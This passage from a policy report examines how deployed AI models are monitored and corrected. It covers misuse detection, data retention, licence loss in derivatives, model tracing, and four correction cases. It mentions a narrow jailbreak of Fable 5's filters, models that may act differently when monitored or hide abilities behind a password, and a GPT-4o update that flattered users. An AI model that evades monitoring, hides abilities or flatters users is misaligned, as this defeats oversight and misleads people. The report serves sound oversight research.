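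Computing cost is not the main obstacle to tests like July's. At advertised prices, ten full runs of "The Last Ones" cost about $850 with Opus 4.6, $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even CAISI can afford that, although these prices leave out staff and hosting a large model. More thorough tests cost more, and a small budget tends to make models look safer than they are. AISI has warned that results depend on how much computing a tester allows the model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

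Tests also become too easy as models improve. No model had completed "The Last Ones" before April 2026, but five had by late July, including one that Moonshot was about to make downloadable. AISI built harder networks with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and by the start of December OpenAI's models had solved the hardest of them. A test that every leading model passes can't show which is the most dangerous or how fast they are improving, so AISI has to keep building new tests on a budget that will not grow before 2030.

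Derivatives need a different approach because there are thousands of them and most are nearly identical to the original. If the water-plant model had hundreds of derivatives, AISI could test the original and one version deliberately made dangerous, then check the few that people download most. This would take weeks rather than years, but it would miss a version that someone altered and kept private.

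## What can be observed once a model is in use

Government testers can establish that a model is able to break into a small company's network, but finding out whether anyone is using it to do so requires monitoring. The provider of a closed model starts with a record of the requests people send. Anyone trying to monitor an open-weight model has to work from download counts, public derivatives and harm that has already come to light.

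### How a provider monitors its own service

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigations start with leads from automated detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts involved. They also use what they learn to improve the company's safeguards.

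The automated tools include classifiers, programs that recognise a particular kind of request or answer. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic blocks plainly forbidden requests to its most capable models, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive. Requests that could help either an attacker or a defender go through the company's programme for verified security professionals. Other misuse is visible only across many requests, so investigators also look for patterns in stored records.

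Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. About two thirds of the users had asked Claude for help writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, and they scored almost ten points above the average.

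The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may well be getting more out of AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts they had plenty of detail on, and Claude itself graded the users' technical skill. The study is good evidence of what some attackers ask for, but it can't show how common each kind of attack is.

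A provider can sometimes reconstruct much of an operation that misuses its model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 target organisations and one operator's online name. They also found that the group had spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system. A victim who found the malware on one computer would have seen only a small part of this.

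Checks on who holds an account are easier to get around. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a victim's API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach an AI service. One of them then used a stolen key to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks, even though the service was monitored. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help when the customer is genuine and somebody else is sending the requests.

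Providers also depend on information from outside their own logs, including tips and public sources. OpenAI disrupted a scam operation in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for fake investments, romance, gambling and impersonating the police. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In another case, OpenAI's investigators could see in the logs that a user had described certain tactics to ChatGPT, but not whether anyone had used them. They searched public sources and found online activity consistent with those tactics.

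### What misuse reports leave out

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A year earlier the half-yearly figure was 690,000 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The company had many more users by 2026, and its detection may have improved, so the more than sixteenfold increase in bans does not show that misuse grew by as much. The 2026 page also lists more grounds for enforcement, including breaches of the commercial terms and of the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. The total may therefore include people who opened accounts from unsupported countries as well as people who wrote ransomware.

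The published cases are a tiny fraction of these bans. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they aren't typical. They are therefore useful to other companies' security staff, who want to know what is new, but they can't be used to estimate how much misuse there is or what most of it looks like.

A provider cannot tell from its bans how much abuse it missed. It could make a rough estimate by paying testers to pose as abusers and counting how many it caught. That would measure the quality of its monitoring better than the number of bans does, because a provider can ban many users whether its detection is very good or very poor.

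The same problem affects a reassuring finding in Anthropic's September report. None of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic's explanation, that these models have extra safeguards, is plausible. But Fable 5 was available for only the last few months of the period, and some abusers may have escaped notice.

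Each provider sees only its own part of an operation. In October 2025 OpenAI found that a group probably based in Russia was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently to feed into other AI models (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025)). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator also used more than one model. If one of the models runs on the group's own computers, no provider can see that part of the operation. An attacker could send harmless-looking questions to the best closed model and incriminating ones to an open-weight model on their own computer.

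Providers of closed models also see less when other businesses build products on those models. Thousands of a business's customers may reach the model through a single account, and the provider may not know who they are or what the product does with the answers. Tse and colleagues concede that closed providers can enforce consistent settings and monitor usage, but say these providers have a narrow view of actual downstream uses. Z.AI, a competitor of those providers, co-wrote the paper, but researchers without such an interest have made the same point about businesses that don't report back to the developer.

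### What outsiders are told

Regulators, the public and sometimes even users depend on the provider for nearly all of this information. In June 2026, and only after a backlash, Anthropic said it would start telling people when it rejected or downgraded their requests to Fable 5 for national security reasons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Until then, a researcher who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether the model was weak or Anthropic had held it back.

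Some disclosure is compulsory. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which follows a format set by the EU, describes how the company combines its own detection with reports from users. Transparency reports like this one let a regulator compare one period with the next, but they rest on the provider's own counts and definitions, which an outsider can't check without the underlying records.

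Appeals data would help show how often providers ban the wrong people. Anthropic received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, about one for every twenty bans. But a low appeal rate could mean that most bans were justified or that most banned people opened another account instead.

### The cost to privacy

An investigator can find a pattern across many requests only if somebody has kept them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began storing all prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that the policy also covered customers who used the models through another company's cloud. It overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing, and customers could not opt out. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data.

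Anthropic justified the retention rule by saying that Mythos 5 was a large advance in abilities that could do good or harm, and that Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards. It called retention a conservative approach that would let it look for patterns of misuse. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero retention, typically because they handle sensitive material. A hospital that had promised its patients that no outside company would store their records would have had to accept the storage or do without the model. Nothing changed for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept for a time.

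Customers objected, and in September Anthropic began to relax its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which automated monitoring continues but customers can keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn, and in the meantime offered eligible customers temporary use of the Fable models with zero retention. The headline slightly overstates the change, because organisations without express authorisation still need 30-day retention to use these models (Anthropic, *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*).

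OpenAI had announced a rival system, Private Safety Processing, in August. It is supposed to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts or the model's answers. If either system works, providers may less often have to choose between privacy and monitoring.

If customers keep the records, an abusive customer could block Anthropic's investigators from the data or delete it, so the investigators would need a form of access that prevents both. Classifiers that check each request as it arrives avoid this problem, but they are the part of monitoring most likely to miss an attack split into many steps that each look innocent.

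An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the dispute, because nobody outside the organisation can read its records, including investigators with a good reason to.

### Counting copies and derivatives

The EU's code of practice for AI developers acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, it encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warnings to later users. Most of what outsiders can still observe is on hosting platforms.

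The simplest measure is the download count. gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, which shows that it is popular but not how many people use it. One company's automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, and a service with a million users may need only one download. The count also excludes copies that people share privately or get from another site. Most importantly, it doesn't show whether a model was downloaded by a legitimate user, such as a hospital, or by a criminal.

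Derivatives reveal more, because their makers usually describe what they changed. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to restrictions on use, such as a ban on surveillance, when people alter a model and publish the result. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one it was based on.

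Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but keeps most of what the model can do. A model's restrictions are in a separate licence or description, which each new developer has to copy across. Xu and colleagues started with 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps. Fine-tuning a model and then compressing the result counts as two steps.

The share of descendants that still showed restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would show them after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five. The share fell in all the major model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, though at different speeds.

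Some developers may have dropped the restrictions deliberately, and others may just have left the licence field empty. To separate these cases, Xu and colleagues measured how often public evidence showed which kind of terms applied, or at least that a model's licence contradicted its parent's. The evidence was sufficient for only 38% of models one step from the original. The figure was somewhat higher over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. The researchers call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because from there on outsiders can't establish the terms for at least 80% of models.

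The low figure for the first step probably matters more than the horizon. Most derivatives are only a few steps from an original, so the largest number of doubtful cases occurs there. A platform that wanted to enforce a developer's restrictions would often be unable to tell whether a derivative was subject to them.

Licence restrictions are lost slightly more often when someone merges a restricted model with an unrestricted one. The resulting model had a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The gap persisted after the researchers matched models with similar histories, but differences in the models' ages may account for some of it.

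Ordinary software does better. Xu and colleagues studied Python software packages that depend on code under a strict licence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of the licences fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Software packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form, which may explain the difference. But the comparison is loose, because the scale measures how strict the licences are, not whether an outsider can work out which terms apply.

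The researchers also simulated rules that a platform might impose. Requiring derivatives to inherit their parents' terms had no effect on the horizon until the platform enforced the rule on well over half of the unclear cases, because many model families have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better. At 75% enforcement, it moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, though results varied widely between runs.

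This is partly true because of how the simulated rule was defined. It labelled a model as restricted whenever nobody could find any terms for the model to inherit, and it counted that label as an answer. In practice, some of those labels would be wrong. A declaration would still give the platform something to enforce, but it would not recover the original developer's forgotten restrictions.

The study covers one platform at one point in time. Its software identified parent models from disclosed tags, descriptions and file names, so it would have missed a parent that a developer had hidden. A missing restriction also doesn't cancel anyone's legal duties.

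### Evidence from the harm itself

Sometimes the first sign of how people use an open-weight model is what they have made with it. Casper and colleagues claim that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They cite two sources along with work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images online.

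This is strong evidence that a serious harm is happening, and download counts could not have provided it. But analysts find such an image only after someone has made and shared it. They may learn little from it about who made it or which of many altered models that person used, and the evidence doesn't include images that never leave a private computer. Other harms leave fewer traces. For example, a phishing email written by an open-weight model looks much like one written by a person.

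### Tracing a model

If investigators could identify the model behind a harmful image or service, they could at least warn the developer and ask platforms to remove the version responsible. Researchers have tried three ways to identify the model, but Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical documents they examined for widely used open-weight models.

Developers can add a watermark before releasing a model. The simplest kind changes how the model chooses its words, but it depends on separate software that a user can switch off. Developers can instead build a mark into the weights. This might be a fingerprint, such as a distinctive reply to a secret phrase, or a faint pattern in the values of the weights.

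Marks meant to appear in a model's output can disappear after routine changes, including fine-tuning, merging and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). Some patterns in the weights survive these changes better, but a skilled attacker can combine several changes to remove them, or train a new model on the marked model's answers. Marks that are harder to remove are also often easier to notice.

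Ancestry tests compare the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other, and they require no preparation by the developer. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but charting a platform like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models in a day. The tests are also less reliable for merged models, models trained on another model's outputs, and models whose origin has been deliberately disguised. They may work quite well when the maker of a derivative has just forgotten to name the parent model.

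The third approach, proof of training, would let a developer show cryptographically how it trained a model, for instance that it left out certain data. Producing such a proof for a large model currently takes too much computing power. These proofs could help honest developers earn trust, but someone who had altered a model to commit crimes would have no reason to supply one.

Even a perfect method would identify only the model, not the person using it. If investigators seized a computer after the attack on the water plant and found a model on it, an ancestry test might show that the model came from the developer's published weights. If they had only a record of the commands that reached the plant's controls, they would have no weights to test, and the commands probably wouldn't carry a watermark.

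### What platforms and cloud companies can see

A hosting platform can see who uploaded a model, what they wrote about it and how often people download it. It can also require users to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading. The Swiss open-weight model Apertus is on Hugging Face behind a gate that records each user's agreement to its acceptable use policy, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The platform's list of these accounts could help an investigation, but it doesn't record what people did with the weights. The Apache 2.0 licence also lets anyone who has passed the gate republish the weights without a gate.

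Casper and colleagues report that platforms can struggle to find and remove even publicly visible models that violate their policies. A model's name and description may reveal a violation, especially if its maker advertises that it never refuses requests. If they don't, the platform has to run the model to find out what it does, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this affordably for thousands of models. Testing what a model might do after further fine-tuning costs even more.

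A cloud company that runs an open-weight model as a service can monitor requests much as Anthropic does. It may have less reason to, since the model isn't its own and a customer who dislikes the monitoring can use the same model through a competitor.

A company that only rents out computers usually sees much less than one that runs the model. One of the ShinyHunters operators used ten rented Amazon machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Anthropic could see what the operator was building because the operator was using Claude to help build it. Amazon presumably saw only a customer whose machines were downloading a lot of apps. If the operator had rented more machines to run an open-weight model, Amazon could have seen how much computing power they used, but not the prompts, unless it inspected its customers' private data.

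Better figures from platforms and clouds would fill some of these gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists the effects of models after release among the areas where the public lacks information, and mentions the number of users as one possible threshold for regulation. For an open-weight model, only the platforms and clouds hold anything close to a user count, so they would have to publish usage figures for the threshold to work.

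Useful figures would separate downloads from hosted use and count a model together with its derivatives. They might show that a model with a known fault still had a million hosted users, or that almost everyone had moved to the repaired version. The figures could be published as rounded totals, which would reveal nothing about individual customers. These totals would be minimums because they would leave out private copies.

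Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harm, like those for side effects of medicines. This would work quite well for open-weight models, because victims can report what happened without knowing who ran the model. It would work poorly for secretive misuse, since victims often can't tell that a model was involved.

### Problems that affect both kinds of release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for CAISI, lists gaps in monitoring drawn from 87 papers and three workshops with government officials, companies and academics. One participant said that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", but most of the other complaints applied to closed models as well.

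Participants didn't agree on what to measure or on what an organisation should do when it notices something odd. Databases of AI incidents use different criteria and depend heavily on press coverage, which favours dramatic events. A harm that slightly affects thousands of people may never produce an incident that anyone would think to report.

Many organisations don't check for violations of their terms of use. Employers often can't tell which AI services their staff use, because staff use personal accounts at work. Logs also don't show why someone made a request. Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations can't determine this for certain, so a student's question about malware may look the same as a criminal's.

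Money and incentives make these problems harder to solve. Monitoring costs more when AI agents carry out long tasks, and people can't read the records as fast as the agents produce them. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring. A company that finds a serious incident may prefer not to disclose it, and even a willing company may be unable to share logs that contain personal data. Participants also complained that experts are hard to hire. CAISI appears to have had some trouble keeping them, since four of the eight people who wrote the document had left by the time it was published.

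Models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring. This could make a closed provider's logs, and an outsider's tests of an open-weight copy, less reliable as evidence of how a model behaves when no one is monitoring it.

Rao and colleagues report what practitioners said and wrote, which shows the problems people worry about but not how much harm each one causes. The workshops took place in spring 2025, so some of the tools that were missing then may now exist. Who should do the monitoring was also unsettled. As the table shows, no single observer can see everything under either kind of release.

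| Observer | What it sees of a closed model | What it sees of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, answers and accounts, within the limits of its retention agreements; little of what happens outside its service | Downloads and public derivatives; nothing of private use |
| Business that builds on the model | Its own customers' use | Its own customers' use |
| Hosting platform | Nothing, as it has no copy | Uploads, descriptions, downloads and any agreement it asks users to accept |
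| Cloud company that runs the model for customers | Whatever its contracts with the developer and customers allow | Requests and accounts, if it chooses to keep records |
| Cloud company that rents out machines | Nothing of the model; only the customer's other activity | The customer's identity and computing use, but not normally the requests |
| Government | What the provider discloses, or what the law lets it demand | Public derivatives, reports of harm and evidence from seized computers |
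| Public researchers | Published reports and their own tests | Public derivatives, download counts and their own tests |
| Victims and other online services | The scam, image or attack, often without knowing which model helped | The same |

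## Cases in which someone tried to correct a released model

Monitoring only helps if someone can act on what it reveals. Four cases from 2024 to 2026 suggest who can. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in steps so that it could still change its plans. Runway, a New York company, deleted an image generator whose weights had been public since 2022.

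Four cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. These four are also well known because each drew public attention. The press doesn't report on a developer that fixes a closed model before anyone complains, or on a company that quietly replaces its copy of an open-weight model with a better one.

### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with people far too readily. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users noticed quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones.

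Only OpenAI could undo the update. It began to do so after three days, on 28 April, and by the next day every free user had the earlier version back. Sam Altman expected to finish with paying users later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and none of them had to install anything.

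The rollback seems to have been easy for OpenAI, since it still had the previous version. The rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the faulty version's advice. It also removed that version from ChatGPT, so outsiders who wanted to study its flattery there had to rely on saved conversations.

Users had no formal way to contest the update or its withdrawal. Public complaint worked because so many people noticed the same problem at once, and it would probably work less well for a fault that harmed only a few people or that most users enjoyed. OpenAI blamed the flattery partly on giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings.

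Complaints also led OpenAI to give a fuller explanation. In a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison welcomed the company's longer account, which described how it tests its updates, having criticised the first as "relatively thin". By then OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, any of which could have introduced a fault that fewer people noticed.

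### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters passed sensitive questions about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests. Anthropic had warned that people would probably find narrower methods.

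Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they asked him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. This account comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

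The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without the government's approval, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide.

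#### The government's account and Anthropic's objection

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that a senior official called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us".

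In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. It said the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair, transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

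The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was judging what the bypass had produced. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as threats, because none was more capable than Mythos. Someone who reasons this way will worry even about a bypass with a harmless result, because it proves that the filters on an unusually capable model can fail.

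Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had designed the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. This creates a "safety margin", so that someone who gets slightly past the filters reaches only borderline material. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within that margin.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the bypass was. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Bloomberg later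 published the letter, but outsiders cannot check the assessment behind it.

The government has a better argument about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem at once. Even if Anthropic was right about the bypass, a voluntary pause of a few days would have been less disruptive than what followed.

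#### The return of the models

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

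It is unclear exactly what satisfied the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic was already doing some of this.

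According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with the decision to shut the model down, especially since Kessler named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks for the Commerce Department.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first two. An agreed scale would have let both sides argue about severity using the same criteria, though it would not have settled the facts.

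#### Who paid and who could object

Fable's users lost access to the model for 18 days. When it came back, its new filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The organisations using Mythos 5 to repair software lost access for two weeks, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore it for many foreign organisations when the controls ended. The order was meant to make AI safer, but it also interrupted AISI's safety evaluation of the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

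The effects spread beyond Anthropic. After a request from the administration, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that allied countries have now seen that they can lose a leading model overnight, which may push them towards open-weight models. This gives the argument from independence an actual example.

Anthropic contested the order by objecting publicly and sending technical staff to Washington. The only court challenge that The Next Web describes came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. The company employs Canadian developers who lost access, and on 23 June it asked a federal court to set the order aside. Anthropic did not join the suit. Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Members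 of Congress questioned Kessler in July, too late to help the people who had lost access.

The case shows that a government can stop a closed model everywhere within hours, even when the developer disagrees, but not that governments will use this power well. A government could act just as fast whether it had good evidence of an attack in progress, had misread a report, or disliked the company. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this was connected to the order. The government also couldn't repair the model, because only Anthropic could train the new filter.

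### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai tried to leave itself time for corrections by releasing GLM-5.3 in steps, first to vetted security partners, then through hosted access, with the weights to come last. At launch people could use the model through Z.ai's API, its subscription for programmers and its coding tool, and the company promised the weights "soon in two weeks", according to SemiAnalysis.

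Until Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, it had nearly all the powers of a closed developer and could still have cancelled the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

The case is weaker evidence of correction than it looks, because Tse and colleagues give the order of the steps but not what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result. Z.ai could still have postponed the weights, but it had already announced roughly when it would release them, which gave it a reason not to. A release that a developer delayed or altered because of what a tester found would be better evidence that staging works.

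The delay did little harm, since people who wanted to run the model themselves waited only two weeks. Z.ai decided when to publish, and outsiders could only object publicly, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did when he warned about open-weight models with leading cyber skills. The framework that Z.ai co-wrote provides only for "ecosystem-level responses" if a developer finds after publication that a model is unacceptably dangerous.

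### Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Its training images came from LAION, a huge public collection. In December 2023, David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported that LAION included links to images of child sexual abuse and that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular model for making explicit images.

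The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it in late August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, as ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal was in line with Thiel's call to withdraw "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse images, but Runway did not say that it was responding to his findings.

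The removal had little effect on the model's availability. By 7 September someone had uploaded a copy to the same platform, in a collection labelled as deprecated Stable Diffusion models. In November 2025, more than a year after the removal, Hugging Face showed the figure 2.36 million next to this copy, apparently its downloads over the past month. A related model in the same collection, which fills in parts of a picture, had 476,000.

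Another upload, which seems from its name to be a version of the same model, had 33,004 downloads in a month on Hugging Face in spring 2025, although its page had no description. On Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page, the uploader of a third copy explained that it was an archive made because Runway had taken down the original.

Users easily found a replacement. In July 2025, the Hugging Face user aki0327 asked for help because Runway's page had disappeared and they could not accept the licence. Another user linked to the surviving copy.

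These download counts show that a publisher hardly restricts anyone who still wants a model by deleting it, though they don't measure how many people used the model for abuse.

The attempt at withdrawal was also limited. Runway deleted its own page, but Hugging Face evidently left up prominent copies that it could have removed. Coordinated removal by several platforms would have made the model harder to find, but users tend to move models banned on one platform to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

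### Comparing the cases

| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked for or found the fault | Users | Amazon's researchers | Vetted security partners | A Stanford researcher |
| Who could act | OpenAI | The government could stop the models; Anthropic could also repair them | Z.ai, until it published the weights | Runway on its own page; platforms for the copies they hosted |
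| Time taken | About four days | Under five hours from the order | A two-week delay before the weights | About eight months |
| Whom the action reached | All ChatGPT users | All customers worldwide | Everyone waiting for the weights | Only people relying on Runway's page |
| Main cost | The withdrawn update | 18 days without Fable | A short wait | A search for another copy |
| Who could contest it | Users, by complaining | Anthropic in talks; a customer in court | Outsiders, by complaining | Anyone, by uploading a copy |

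In both closed cases, outsiders found the fault without having the weights. This weakens the argument from scrutiny only somewhat, because the flattery and the bypass both showed up in the model's ordinary answers. A password that makes a model hide its abilities would have been harder to find. For Stable Diffusion, the important discovery was about the training data, which Thiel could study because LAION had made it public, and the weights alone would not have revealed it.

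The corrections to closed models were also reversible. If the Commerce Department was wrong about Fable, its mistake lasted 18 days, and Anthropic could then restore the same service. Runway could not undo its release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024 or since, even if publishing the model was a mistake. But users who disagreed with Runway's deletion could ignore it, while those who disagreed with the Commerce Department had to wait. Being able to ignore a correction protects users if the correction is wrong, but it also makes a good correction hard to enforce.

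### Whether users adopt a fix

The best argument for correcting open-weight models is that anyone can publish a repaired version and users will switch to it. Tse and colleagues warn that there is no guarantee of this. None of these cases tests the argument, and nobody seems to have published a figure for how many users of a major open-weight model moved to a repaired version, so how well community fixes spread remains untested.

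The closest case to a community repair is LAION's cleanup of its dataset after Thiel's report. LAION worked with Thiel and with organisations that combat child abuse, and it released the cleaned version for future research. Thiel praised the improvements. But the cleanup only helps models trained on the new version. It did not change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people were still downloading in large numbers a year later.

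Downloads would be a poor measure of how many users have switched to a repaired model, because people who already have the faulty original can keep using it without downloading anything. Suppose that in one month the repaired model has 900,000 downloads and the original 100,000. The repaired model would account for 90% of that month's downloads even if a few million people were still running the original.

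Companies that host open-weight models could better measure adoption of a fix by counting requests to each version before and after the fix comes out. They would learn how fast their customers switched and whether a warning or a deadline made a difference. They could also remove the old version from their service, which would bring adoption among those customers to 100%, though private copies would remain uncounted.

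## What the law lets governments do about open and closed models

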